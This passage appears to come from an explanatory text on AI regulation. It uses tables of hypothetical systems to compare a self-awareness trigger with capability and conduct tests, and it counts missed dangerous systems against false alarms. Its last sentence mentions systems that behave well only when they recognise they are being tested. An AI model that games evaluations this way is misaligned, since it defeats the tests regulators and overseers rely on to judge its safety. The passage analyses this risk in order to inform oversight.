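| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-aware | 4 | 6 | 10 |
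| Not self-aware | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

If self-awareness is the only trigger, the regulator stops 10 systems, of which four are dangerous and six are harmless. It misses the other 12 of the 16 dangerous systems (75%), even though a self-aware system is three times as likely to be dangerous as one that isn't (40% against about 13%).

Suppose the regulator tests capability and conduct instead. The tests catch 3 of the 4 dangerous self-aware systems and 9 of the 12 other dangerous ones. They also stop 1 harmless self-aware system and 7 other harmless ones.

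Zhao would object that the 12 shouldn't count as dangerous, because people could control them after release. If he is right, the 9 of them that fail the tests are false alarms. The table gives the results both ways.

| Trigger | If the 12 are dangerous | If people can control the 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-awareness only | misses 12, stops 6 harmless | misses 0, stops 6 harmless |
| Capability and conduct only | misses 4, stops 8 harmless | misses 1, stops 17 harmless |
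| Either | misses 3, stops 13 harmless | misses 0, stops 22 harmless |

If Zhao is right, the regulator misses one more dangerous system and stops 11 more harmless ones by testing capability and conduct than by testing self-awareness alone. If Zhao is wrong, testing self-awareness alone misses eight more dangerous systems than testing capability and conduct. Stopping a harmless system wastes money and delays its benefits, but missing a dangerous one could end humanity. Stopping any system that meets either trigger misses the fewest dangerous systems in both cases, but it also causes the most false alarms.

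These figures are for a regulator who can recognize self-awareness without error. If the regulator's test found only half of the self-aware systems in each group, the self-awareness trigger would miss two dangerous systems even if Zhao were right, while the trigger based on capability and conduct would miss one. The tests of capability and conduct could also do worse than in the example, especially with systems that behave well only when they recognize that they are being tested.
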